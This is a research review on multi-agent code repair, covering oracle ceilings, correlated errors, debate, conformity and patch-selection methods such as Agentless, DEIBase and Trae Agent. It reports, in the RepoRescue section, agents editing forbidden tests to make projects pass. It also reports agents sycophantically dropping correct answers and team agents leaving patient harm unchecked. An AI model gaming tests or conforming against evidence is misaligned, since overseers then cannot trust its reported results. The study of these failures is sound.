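If all the analysts are wrong about a bug, no vote or final judge can select a right answer from theirs. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls the rate at which this happens β. A system that only selects among its analysts' answers can be right at most 1 − β of the time, which is also called the oracle rate.

The correlation between pairs of models does not determine β. An example based on Chen's proof uses four bugs and three analysts, A, B and C, in two different cases:

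| Bug | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all three right | all three wrong |
| 2 | A and B wrong | only A wrong |
| 3 | A and C wrong | only B wrong |
| 4 | B and C wrong | only C wrong |

In both cases, each analyst is wrong on two of the four bugs and each pair is wrong together on exactly one, so the errors of any two analysts have zero correlation. The ceiling is 100% in case 1, because each bug has at least one analyst who gets it right, and 75% in case 2, because all the analysts are wrong on the same bug. Majority voting does worse in case 1, where it gets one bug right, than in case 2, where it gets three. A panel designer who knows only the pairwise correlation cannot tell how much a perfect judge could gain or whether a simple vote would be enough.

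Chen measured β directly on current models, and the results depended strongly on the type of task:

| Task | Models | Problems | Best single model | All models wrong | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 0% | 100% |

In maths, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of the problems. The actual rate was about two and a half times as high. The programming figure comes from running each program against tests, but it is based on only five problems, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 17.6%.

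The result for science reflects the format of the questions, because at least one of 52 models choosing among a few options is likely to pick the right one, if only by luck. When Chen removed the options and had 18 models write their own answers, all 18 failed on the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7%). Code repair is closer to this second format, because the analysts have no list of patches to choose from. A panel of three models is also less likely to produce a correct answer than a large pool that includes the same three.

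### What code repair adds

Different systems fix different bugs. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* that six leaderboard systems together solved 443 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, while the best of them solved 396. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a different kind of repair. For *RepoRescue*, they collected 193 Python projects that had worked in their original environment but stopped working on a modern version of Python. Five agent systems each tried once to restore every project's tests. The best, GPT-5.2 running in OpenAI's Codex, succeeded on 51.8% of the projects, and at least one of the five succeeded on 62.7%.

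Some of those successes came from agents editing the tests, which the rules forbade. Once Lin and colleagues removed these edits, the best system scored 49.7% and the five together 54.9%, so the gap halved to about five points. On 122 Java projects, with test edits also removed, three systems together reached 77.9%, against 71.3% for the best. Before test edits were removed, at least three of the five Python systems succeeded on only 45.1% of the projects, so relying on the majority would have been worse than using the best system alone.

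Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the systems, citing their finding that successful systems edited less similar sets of files on the harder projects. But each system attempted each project only once, and a second attempt by GPT-5.2 might also have succeeded on projects where its first failed. Without repeated runs, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from using different models and how much from making more attempts.

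The number of attempts also complicates the comparison between one model and several in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025). Ten small and mid-sized models from five families each wrote ten fixes for each of 525 Java bugs. The best model produced a fix that passed the tests for 112 bugs, and the ten models together did so for 205, 83% more. However, the combined pool contained 100 fixes per bug, compared with ten from the best model.

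They then narrowed the pool to ten fixes per bug, using different rules. The results suggest that models often write similar wrong code:

| How ten fixes were chosen from 100 | Bugs with a passing fix |
|---|---|
| Most similar to the other fixes | 25 |
| First fix from each model | 97 |
| Deliberately varied | 164 |

Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call the poor result in the first row the "popularity trap". It is partly due to the set-up, because the ten most typical fixes are probably close copies of one another and amount to only a few real attempts. The varied shortlist is better evidence that variety helps. It fixed 164 bugs, 52 more than the best single model, with no more test runs, although writing the 100 candidates took far more computation.

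Current models fairly often write identical patches. In *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5, GPT 5.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max on 339 issues, using the same simple agent software. They counted two patches as identical if they differed at most in comments and formatting. On the 230 issues from SWE-bench Verified, each pair of models wrote identical patches for 29% to 36% of the issues both had solved. On the 109 newer issues from SWE-bench-Live, the range was 16% to 37%.

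These figures cover only correct patches, so they do not measure shared errors. Many bugs have one obvious fix, which two independent programmers would write identically. Peng and colleagues also kept only issues with a single failing test. These may have simpler fixes than most, which may have raised the figures.

Another possible reason is that the models have memorized the same developers' fixes. Claude reproduced the developers' patch in 48% of the issues it solved on SWE-bench Verified, but in 26% of those it solved among the newer issues. The share also fell from 40% to 31% for GPT and from 35% to 29% for DeepSeek. Memorization of some older fixes would explain these drops, but Peng and colleagues point out that the newer issues are also harder and may have fewer simple solutions. Neither explanation fits Qwen, whose share rose from 40% to 56%.

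### New prompts, new samples or different models

A designer who wants more varied analyses can change the prompts, draw more samples from one model, or add models from other companies.

Changing the prompts did little to make the models more independent in Kohli's experiment. The nine models were worth 2.17 effective votes with reworded instructions and 2.15 with the possible answers listed in reverse order. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94, perhaps because their reasoning led them to the same mistakes.

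These were small changes to one classification task, whereas a repair prompt can direct an agent to a different kind of fix. TraceRepair lost some fixes whenever its designers removed one of its three repair strategies, which is some evidence that varied prompts help with code repair. The test does not show whether a second agent using one of the remaining strategies would have found the lost fixes.

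Samples from one model differ least. Chen drew repeated answers from the best model in a pool and found a correlation of 0.80 between their errors on exam questions, which makes three samples equivalent to 1.15 independent votes. Kim and colleagues report that Fan Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that code written by a model varies less than the code it learned from, and that changing the prompt or raising the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) does not fix this. Coding agents may vary more than these results suggest, since a different first search can take an agent into different files. That would help explain why repeated runs of one agent are useful, but none of these experiments measured how much agents vary.

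Analyses from different models are more independent than repeated samples from one model, provided the models are about equally accurate. For models of similar accuracy, Chen found a correlation of 0.42, which makes three of them equivalent to 1.63 independent votes. Three such models scored 2.7 points higher on average than three samples of the best one. On competition maths, the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. Combining models of unequal accuracy usually lowered the score. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, the majority vote scored 10 points below the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones.

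Coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models judge independently. Among Kohli's judges, the correlation averaged about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each company left seven judges, equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, which was fewer than the original nine judges provided.

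Mixing model families may barely reduce the number of shared mistakes, even where it lowers the correlation. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, the false-agreement formula predicts that both will accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 but improving both models so that each accepts only 15% of false claims reduces it to 6.8%.

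Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. They judged each claim with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two of the five families each contained only one model, a weaker one, which made the mixed pairs look worse. Even without those families, the gain was at most one point. A reviewer from another family may likewise be worth less than its independence suggests if it is weaker than the model it reviews.

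In all these comparisons, every model had the same material to read, so the results don't show what happens when analysts start from different parts of a project. The closest evidence is that SWE-Debate did much better when its agents could compare several routes through the code than when they had only one.

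## What changes when agents read one another's analyses?

When agents revise their analyses after reading one another's, some wrong analyses become right and some right ones become wrong. Whether the revision round is worth running depends on how many analyses change in each direction, which in turn depends on how good the agents were at the start.

Suppose an analyst diagnoses 70 of 100 bugs correctly. After reading the other analyses, it abandons 10% of its right diagnoses and corrects 20% of its wrong ones:

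| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first (70) | 63 | 7 |
| Wrong at first (30) | 6 | 24 |

It ends with 69. The analyst corrects its mistakes at twice the rate at which it spoils its right answers, but it has more than twice as many right answers to spoil. In general, if a is the share of analyses that are right at first, v is the share of those that the analyst abandons, and w is the share of wrong ones that it corrects, then

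share right afterwards = a(1 − v) + (1 − a)w

A round in which agents read one another's analyses and revise their own helps only if w/v is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the chance that an analysis was right before the round, w is the chance that revision corrects a wrong analysis, and v is the chance that it makes a right one wrong. That threshold is 1 for an analyst that is right half the time, 2.3 at 70% and 9 at 90%, so the more accurate the analysts are, the harder it is for revision to help. The same arithmetic applies when a reviewer edits a finished patch.

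The number of right analyses can also stay the same while the oracle rate falls. In the earlier example of three agents and ten issues, each agent was right on six. Suppose that the two wrong agents on issues 6 and 8 blame the same function, and that whenever two agents agree, the third adopts their view. Issues 5 and 7 each gain a right analysis, and issues 6 and 8 each lose their only one. The total stays at 18 out of 30, but the oracle rate falls from 80% to 60% because the final judge has no right analysis to pick for issues 6 and 8. SLEAN has some protection against this because its arbiter receives the first audits along with the revised ones. In SWE-Debate, the agent that writes the synthesis receives only the refined plans.

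### What happens when an agent reconsiders alone

A model may change its answer simply because it is prompted to reconsider, so measuring the effect of the other agents' analyses requires a comparison group that reconsiders without them. *The Cost of Consensus* used two such groups. In every condition, teams of ten copies of a small model answered a question separately and then revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, each copy read the answers and reasoning of the other nine. In the first comparison group, called self-correction, each copy got the same kind of prompt with only its own previous answer. In the second, each copy read other copies' reasoning about unrelated problems. The team's answer was the one with the most votes.

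The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school maths problems with unusually large numbers, and from a set of hard university-level multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and accounting. The figures are the percentage of team answers that were right:

| Questions | Model | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
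| Maths | Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Maths | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Multiple choice | Ministral-3-8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

Debate scored below self-correction in all six rows, though the gaps for Llama were small enough to be chance. Qwen got only 25.6% of the maths problems right in a single attempt, so without the self-correction condition, debate would have appeared to more than double its accuracy.

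The study identifies three routes to failure, one of which is conformity. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen agents adopted the team's most common answer from the previous round 85.5% of the time. By the end, 90.1% of each team agreed, compared with 81.7% when the agents reconsidered alone. A panel of three is not small enough to avoid this effect. On the maths problems, the adoption rate was already 69.4% when an agent read two others, and rose only to 73.4% when it read nine. The adoption rate is a poor guide to harm by itself because it does not account for whether the popular answer was right.

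Debate can also make answers worse through "contextual fragility", in which a longer prompt disrupts sound reasoning. Ministral agents abandoned 70.0% of their right maths answers during debate and corrected only 10.7% of their wrong ones, and they agreed with one another less than when they worked alone. Part of this may be an artefact of the 350-token cap the researchers set on each maths response. In pilot runs on the multiple-choice questions, the same cap cut off Ministral's answers during debate so often that 82.2% were unusable, and the researchers raised it to 1,024 tokens for those questions only.

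The final vote can also discard a right answer that some of the agents still hold. At the end of the maths debates, at least one of the ten Ministral agents had the right answer on 53.0% of the problems, but the team's vote was right on 20.7%. In 100 of 300 trials, self-correction solved a problem that debate did not, and in those trials an average of 4.8 of the ten agents had been right before the debate began.

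All three models are small, and every team consisted of identical copies. In a preliminary test, a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, adopted the popular answer even more often, at a rate of 95.4%.

### Other agents' answers and other agents' reasons

An agent that reads another agent's analysis learns both its conclusion and the reasoning behind it. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of each separately. Five copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from a broad knowledge test and disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each copy then answered those questions again under three conditions: alone, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing the answers with their reasoning. That gave 5,200 cases, each pairing one copy with one question.

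Agents changed their answers in 37% of cases when they reconsidered alone, 47% when they saw the others' answers and 51% when they also saw the reasoning. More than half of the agents that changed after seeing the others' answers had also changed when alone. The table sorts the changes by how much an agent had to see before it changed its answer. An agent counts in the second row only if it kept its answer when alone, and in the third only if it also kept it after seeing the others' answers without the reasoning. The last two rows include only switches to an answer that another agent had given.

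| What it took to change the answer | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request to reconsider | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| The others' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| The others' reasoning as well | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Reconsidering alone produced the best balance of corrections to new errors. Seeing the others' answers still helped slightly. Among agents that changed their answers only after reading the others' reasoning, however, more switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This group excludes agents that had already changed their answers, so the result does not mean that reasoning is harmful in general. Individual accuracy on the disputed questions rose from 42.2% after reconsidering alone to 45.9% with the others' reasoning.

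The majority vote was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions, whether the agents used self-reflection or the full exchange of analyses. Compared with self-reflection, the exchange corrected the vote on 107 questions, made it wrong on another 107, and used 57% more tokens.

One reason the flows cancel is that many wrong agents had no colleague with the right answer. This was true of 891 of the 1,811 wrong agents that kept their answers when alone. Of the other 920, 349 (38%) switched to the right answer after seeing the others' answers. Of the 1,466 right agents that had kept their answers when alone, 295 (20%) gave them up. Wrong agents that could see a right answer were more likely to switch than right agents were, but not by enough to make up for the wrong agents that had no right answer to see.

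Agents were also influenced more by how many peers gave an answer than by whether it was correct. Hao and colleagues controlled how many of an agent's four peers had the right answer. The agent answered correctly 5.6% of the time when none did, 14.0% when one did, 61.2% when two did and 89.2% when three did. If code repair works the same way, a single analyst that finds the true fault will seldom persuade the others.

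A convincing explanation can make a wrong answer spread further. In another test, an agent that started with the right answer saw one peer's wrong answer, either alone or with a plausible false explanation. Adding the explanation raised the rate at which the agent adopted the wrong answer in all three models, from 64.4% to 87.0% for GPT-4o, from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o had tended to give way, so the rates are higher than ordinary debate would produce and the comparison between models is unfair to GPT-4o.

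### Sycophancy between agents

Sycophancy is one proposed reason that agents' answers conform. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as sycophantic towards another when it agrees excessively, putting harmony ahead of its job in the debate. A debater's job is to keep an accurate position when others disagree. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so a habit of agreeing with users may carry over to other agents.

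Yao and colleagues ran debates between copies of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B on general-knowledge and commonsense questions. They had GPT-5-mini read the debates and score each agent's sycophancy from 0 to 100, meaning how far it echoed the others without reasoning of its own. The score correlated strongly with how often agents abandoned right answers during a disagreement (r = 0.902). But the scoring prompt lists changing an answer to match the others as a sign of sycophancy, so the two measures partly overlap by design. This overlap weakens the correlation as evidence that sycophancy causes agents to abandon right answers.

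Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. They tested ten groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini and two smaller models, and compared the vote after debate with a vote on the first answers. Debate lowered accuracy for all ten groups on commonsense questions but raised it for six on school maths. A group of two Llama-3.1-8B agents and one weaker Mistral-7B agent became less accurate on every test, falling from 51.8% to 43.6% on general knowledge, even though the stronger model held the majority.

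Wynn and colleagues tried to reduce changes from right to wrong answers by telling each agent that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one and should maximise its total. The prompt did not significantly reduce these changes, and in many cases they became more common. The idea came from political science, where paying survey respondents for correct answers makes their answers less partisan.

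Prompts that set an agent's personality did little better. Yao and colleagues wrote eight, ranging from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony, and tested them in pairs. Two peacemakers generally did badly. Qwen alone scored 85.50% on the commonsense questions. Across all the personality pairings, two copies of Qwen scored between 81.98% and 83.87%, and a mixed pair of Qwen and Llama scored between 78.95% and 82.06%.

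Hao and colleagues targeted the intervention more narrowly. They predicted which 20% of cases were most likely to end in a switch to a peer's answer and gave the agents in those cases a prompt that encouraged independence. Harmful switches, from a right answer to a wrong one, fell by 1.4 percentage points, but helpful switches, from wrong to right, fell by 2.1, and there was no detectable gain in accuracy.

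### Agreement that changes nothing

Newer models sometimes shift their answers far less than GPT-4o did. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) gave 50 survey questions on political and social issues to groups of two or three models. Some groups were copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some combined three GPT-5.6 versions, and some mixed Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines. The instructions for each reply were friendly, neutral or hostile.

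Models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones, but they rarely changed their own answers. In debates between two models, they switched options in 4% to 5% of turns, and across all groups, the last answer matched the first in 92% to 97% of comparisons. Forcing one model to argue the opposite side raised its partner's switching rate only from 6.4% to 7.7%.

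These questions have no right answer, so the result cannot show whether the models were right to keep their views. Hao and colleagues also counted changes only on questions where the copies had already disagreed, where a switch is most likely. The two sets of figures are therefore not comparable. Still, Qian's results are a warning against treating agents' statements of agreement as evidence, because the same models could sound friendly or hostile while holding the same view.

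The models that did switch usually conceded a specific point. In one debate, a model changed its answer after its partner pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which it had not considered. Qian suggests, without testing it, that agents with the same prompt and knowledge rarely have such missing information to give each other, and that designers should give them different information or tools. In code repair, this would mean sending analysts to different parts of the project, so that each has something to tell the others.

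### What the rules of a debate reward

A language model's instructions set its goal in a debate. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that the two usual sets of instructions give agents the wrong goal. In competitive debate, each agent defends an assigned side and tries to convince a judge, while in consensus-seeking debate, the agents try to agree.

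Their argument starts with a judge who must answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a response contains a mistake. The judge begins with some odds, from the question and the debaters' first answers, and each message shifts them:

log-odds after the debate = log-odds before + l(A) + l(B)

For each debater's message, l is the logarithm of the ratio of the message's probability if the true answer is yes to its probability if the true answer is no. A message that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and a logarithm of 0, so it should not change the judge's belief.

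A debater rewarded only for winning has an incentive to write that kind of message, because it argues just as hard when it is wrong. Game theorists call this cheap talk, since the debater gives up nothing by making the claims. Chen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, competitive debate leaves an ideal judge no better off than before, and real judges can end up worse off because confident language sways them. They acknowledge that competitive debate helped in earlier experiments.

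Another problem is that agents rewarded for agreeing drop the points on which they differ, some of which might have changed the judge's decision. Removing information can never make an ideal judge more accurate.

Chen and colleagues propose a collaborative debate in which each agent tries to supply true information that the others lack. Each agent must quote its evidence, and a program checks that the quotation matches the source exactly. The agent also looks for weaknesses in its own claims, concedes the others' correct points and states its confidence. When the agents' first answers agree, the system skips the debate.

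Their proofs rank collaborative debate first, consensus-seeking second and competitive last, but the comparison is uneven. They judge competitive debate by its worst possible outcome and the other two by their best. The experiments are better evidence. In these, pairs of models looked for mistakes in GPT-4's responses to three kinds of task, and the first model in each pair also acted as judge. The score combines precision (the share of flagged responses that were faulty) with recall (the share of faulty responses that were flagged) and gives recall more weight. Each figure is an average over ten runs:

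| Pair | Better model alone | Collaborative | Consensus-seeking | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 83.1 | 82.4 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.9 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 79.8 | 77.2 | 60.8 |

Competitive debate performed very poorly. Collaborative debate scored 0.6 to 2.6 points higher than consensus-seeking debate, a modest gain for a redesigned protocol, and it did not make up for a weak partner when GPT-4o-mini was paired with one. A score that favours recall also penalises false alarms only lightly, and in code repair false alarms lead to unnecessary edits.

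SWE-Debate's prompts are closer to the consensus-seeking kind, yet Li and colleagues found that it resolved fewer issues when they removed the debate. Removing the debate also removed many model calls, which could explain the drop, so the result does not contradict the argument about incentives.

### When checking is nobody's job

Agents can also fail by leaving a problem for someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group are slow to help in an emergency. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in two software tasks, using five Claude models. The study compared a single coding agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

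In one task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose a balance between them. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the other task, which was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A small gap on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model will have a small gap on another.

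The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Agents in teams kept to their own modules and ignored the harm, explained it away or left it to others. Controlling for the three behaviours in a statistical model reduced the single agent's lead, averaged across models, from 24 points to 4. However, Sonnet knew how each run had turned out when it labelled the transcripts, which may have biased its labels. On the recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

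Several remedies did not reliably close the gap, including having coders review one another's work, adding dedicated reviewers, telling reviewers to look for safety problems, and making every coder personally responsible for the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with the two strongest models on the sepsis task. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, and one coder became the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Even then, Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind on the recommender.

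The finding carries over only loosely, because this team divided the work among its members, whereas a panel's analysts all study the same issue. The outcome was also a choice between two goals rather than a correct or incorrect bug fix. But an analyst may likewise leave a doubtful claim for the judge to check, and a judge that only reads reports may assume that an analyst has already run the code. Giving one agent the job of running the final patch, and the authority to reject it, would make clear who is responsible for checking it.

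### Why code may be different

Apart from SWE-Debate's ablation and those two software tasks, the experiments above used exam questions, opinion questions or tasks that involved finding mistakes in written responses, so the agents could offer one another little besides arguments. In code repair, an agent can also share a record of what the program did or a failing test that the others can run themselves.

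A log of the program's run should shift the judge's odds far more than a confidently written paragraph. If an analyst claims that a loop stops before it reaches a certain line, the log will differ depending on whether the claim is true. It also does not depend on how many agents believe the claim. In the Java compression bug that Wu and colleagues used as an example, even if three agents had agreed that the subtraction was at fault, the log would still have shown that the program never reached it.

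Coding agents usually act on corrections. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) traced failed patches to false claims in the agents' reasoning and replayed the runs with a single message that corrected one such claim. In 89.0% of the replays, the agent fixed the defect that the claim had caused. The revised patches differed from the originals by a median of 13 lines, while the originals had changed a median of 101, so the agents generally kept most of their earlier work.

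The effect on complete fixes was much smaller. Correcting the key false claims would raise the resolve rate on 100 tasks only from 53.0% to 58.5%, averaged over four models, because most failing patches had other defects. Agents introduced some of these defects while editing, after sound reasoning. The corrections were also true, whereas a reviewing agent would first have to find the false claim. An agent that accepts true corrections this readily may also accept false ones.

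Evidence from running code also has limits. A failing test proves that the program does not do what the test expects, but the agent that wrote the test may have misread the issue. Wu and colleagues point out that one log can fit several explanations. In TraceRepair, a language model writes the criticism, and no program checks it against the log. Many issues lack a test that reproduces the fault.

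None of these experiments measures how often agents abandon a correct diagnosis during a revision round on code, with and without test results. TraceRepair comes closest, but its debate starts only after every patch has failed the tests, so the agents have no correct patch to abandon.

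## How are conflicting analyses and patches combined into one?

A developer applies only one patch, so a pipeline that has produced several must pick one, merge them or write a new one. Some methods count how many agents wrote the same patch, while others run tests, ask a model for its opinion, or look for small edits that recur across patches. Even counting, which looks simplest, requires a way to tell whether two patches are the same.

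### When two patches count as the same

Two agents may write the same fix with different comments and spacing, and a plain text comparison would count these as different patches. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by normalising each patch. It parses the code before and after the patch into syntax trees, which record the code's structure but not its layout. It then converts both trees back into code in one standard style, removes the documentation text and takes the difference. Patches with the same difference count as one.

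Patches that do the same thing can still look different after normalisation. For a Python list, `if not items` and `if len(items) == 0` are equivalent, but their syntax trees differ. *Semantic Voting* (2026) instead compares the behaviour of newly written programs. It runs every program on the same generated inputs and records each result, including errors. It then groups programs with identical records and returns the shortest program from the largest group that ran without errors. Patches to a large project are harder to compare this way, because someone has to set up the project before any input reaches the changed code.

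A poor definition of when two patches are the same can also bias the vote. One production repair system wrote some patches that included a new test for the bug and some that did not, and its majority rule chose a patch without a test whenever those were more common. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) reports that the developers solved this by grouping patches by the fix alone, ignoring any tests. Within a group, the selector now prefers a patch with a test, and then the one with fewer lines.

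### Filter with tests, then vote

Agentless has a single model, GPT-4o in the 2024 experiments, write 40 patches for each issue, ten for each of four guesses about where to edit. It narrows them down in three steps:

1. It runs the project's existing tests on the unpatched code and keeps those that pass. The model removes any that a correct fix might have to change. The rest serve as regression tests, which check that old behaviour still works, and only the patches with the fewest failures go on.
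2. The model writes 40 tests meant to reproduce the issue. Agentless discards those that do not show the problem in the unpatched code and picks the most common of the rest. Patches that fail this test drop out, but if every patch fails it, Agentless ignores the test.
3. It normalises the remaining patches and submits the most common one.

On the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, voting alone resolved 77. Adding regression tests raised this to 81, and adding reproduction tests raised it to 96. For 126 issues, at least one of the 40 patches was correct, so the full procedure failed to select a correct patch for 30 of them.

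Most of the gain came from the reproduction tests, even though most of those tests were wrong. The model produced a test that showed the problem for 213 issues, but the developers' fix passed the test for only 94 of them. Many of the faulty tests probably did no harm because every patch failed them, so Agentless fell back on the regression tests. A faulty test can prevent an issue from being fixed only when the correct patches fail it and a wrong one passes.

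Voting typically fails when several runs converge on the same plausible but wrong fix, which *EGSS* (2026) calls a consensus error. Sampling more patches does little to prevent this, because a new patch seldom overturns a large lead. Agentless stopped improving at around 40 patches.

Regression tests miss many wrong patches, because a wrong patch often leaves the bug in place and breaks nothing else. *Trae Agent* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2025), which describes the ByteDance system that later led SWE-bench Verified, compares regression test results with hidden test results on 20,000 patches. The regression tests caught 2,231 of the 8,839 wrong patches, about a quarter, and rejected 737 of the 11,161 correct ones.

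Several patches often pass every test. *Co-PatcheR* (2025) compares three ways of choosing among them, starting from the same 60 patches per issue. A majority vote resolved 46.0% of the issues, a ranking by Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 45.0%, and a model trained to score patches resolved 36.4%. The vote's one-point lead over Claude's ranking may be due to chance, but the vote needs no further model calls.

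### Score each patch with a committee

*Diversity Empowers Intelligence* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents DEIBase, a system that chooses among patches from several coding agents by review instead of counting. For each patch, a language model receives the issue, related code from the project, and the changed code before and after the edit. It explains the issue, why the related code matters, whether the patch changes the right place, how the patch fixes the issue and whether it conflicts with other code. It then scores the patch from 1 to 10, with a heavy penalty for editing the wrong place. The model does this ten times for each patch, and DEIBase selects the patch with the highest average score.

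Zhang and colleagues tested DEIBase on SWE-bench Lite with four open-source agents, the best of which resolved 27.3% of the issues alone. With DEIBase, the group resolved 34.3%, or 21 more of the 300 issues. Without the written explanations, the rate fell by about two percentage points. In a larger test with ten agents, the average agent resolved 26.6%, and the oracle rate was 54.3%. DEIBase resolved 35.7%, closing about a third of that gap. It reached 35.0% with only the first five agents.

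This committee consists of ten reviews by one model, GPT-4o. Averaging their scores reduces random variation but doesn't correct a misreading that all ten share. The committee also doesn't run any code, so its typical error is a high score for a patch that reads well but fails.

### Vote first, then check the winner

*Trae Achieves #1 on SWE-bench Verified* (Gao and Tian, 2025) describes an early version of ByteDance's selector. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini write the patches, and regression tests remove some of them. The system groups patches with identical syntax trees and provisionally chooses the patch from the largest group. A selector agent, which can search the project and run commands, then checks whether that patch behaves as it should. If the agent finds no problem, the patch is final. Otherwise, the system keeps one copy of each distinct patch and several selector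 agents vote among them. The patch with the most votes wins, and a tie leads to more rounds.

The number of copies of a patch therefore counts as evidence in the first vote, but the selector agents in the second don't see it. Gao and Tian explain that repeated patches lengthen the prompt and can bias a selector by dominating its input.

The first selector used OpenAI's o1 to pick the best patch after regression testing. It did best with five or six candidates. With eight or nine, it did worse than with three or four, even though the oracle rate (the share of issues with at least one correct candidate) kept rising. The new selector reached 70.6% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 60.6% to 62.6% for single attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

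To compare selection rules fairly, every rule must choose from the same patches. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one such design, which stores eight patches per issue before testing any selector. The experiments in *Trae Agent* also use shared pools. They test a later version of the selector, which removes duplicates, runs regression tests and then goes straight to a vote among selector agents. Augment, one of its rivals, has a model compare all the patches with the issue in a single prompt and name the best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the choice under every rule, and each pool held three patches per issue. One pool came entirely from Claude and the other from Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1:

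| Rule | Claude's patches | Mixed patches |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 61.3% | 56.3% |
| DEIBase | 62.3% | 55.9% |
| Augment | 63.1% | 58.9% |
| Trae Agent | 66.4% | 65.7% |
| Oracle rate | 70.0% | 73.4% |

Trae Agent closed more than half of the gap between a random choice and the oracle rate in both pools. DEIBase barely differed from a random choice, a much weaker result than its designers found in 2024. ByteDance's researchers ran DEIBase as a comparison for their own system, Trae Agent, and may not have tuned it as carefully.

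Mixing the models raised the oracle rate by 3.4 points, but Trae Agent scored slightly lower on the mixed pool than on Claude's patches alone. The two other models fixed some issues that Claude had missed, but they also gave the selector more wrong patches to choose from. If the selector agent misreads the issue in the same way as the coding agents, it may also write a test that the popular wrong patch passes.

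### Write a new patch from all the candidates

Writing a new patch might solve an issue that every candidate gets wrong. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) presents a model that reads several candidate patches, summarises how they differ and writes a new one. Combining candidates improved its results on SWE-bench Verified, although the model had not been trained to do this. SWE-Debate's architect agent does the same with plans before any patch is written.

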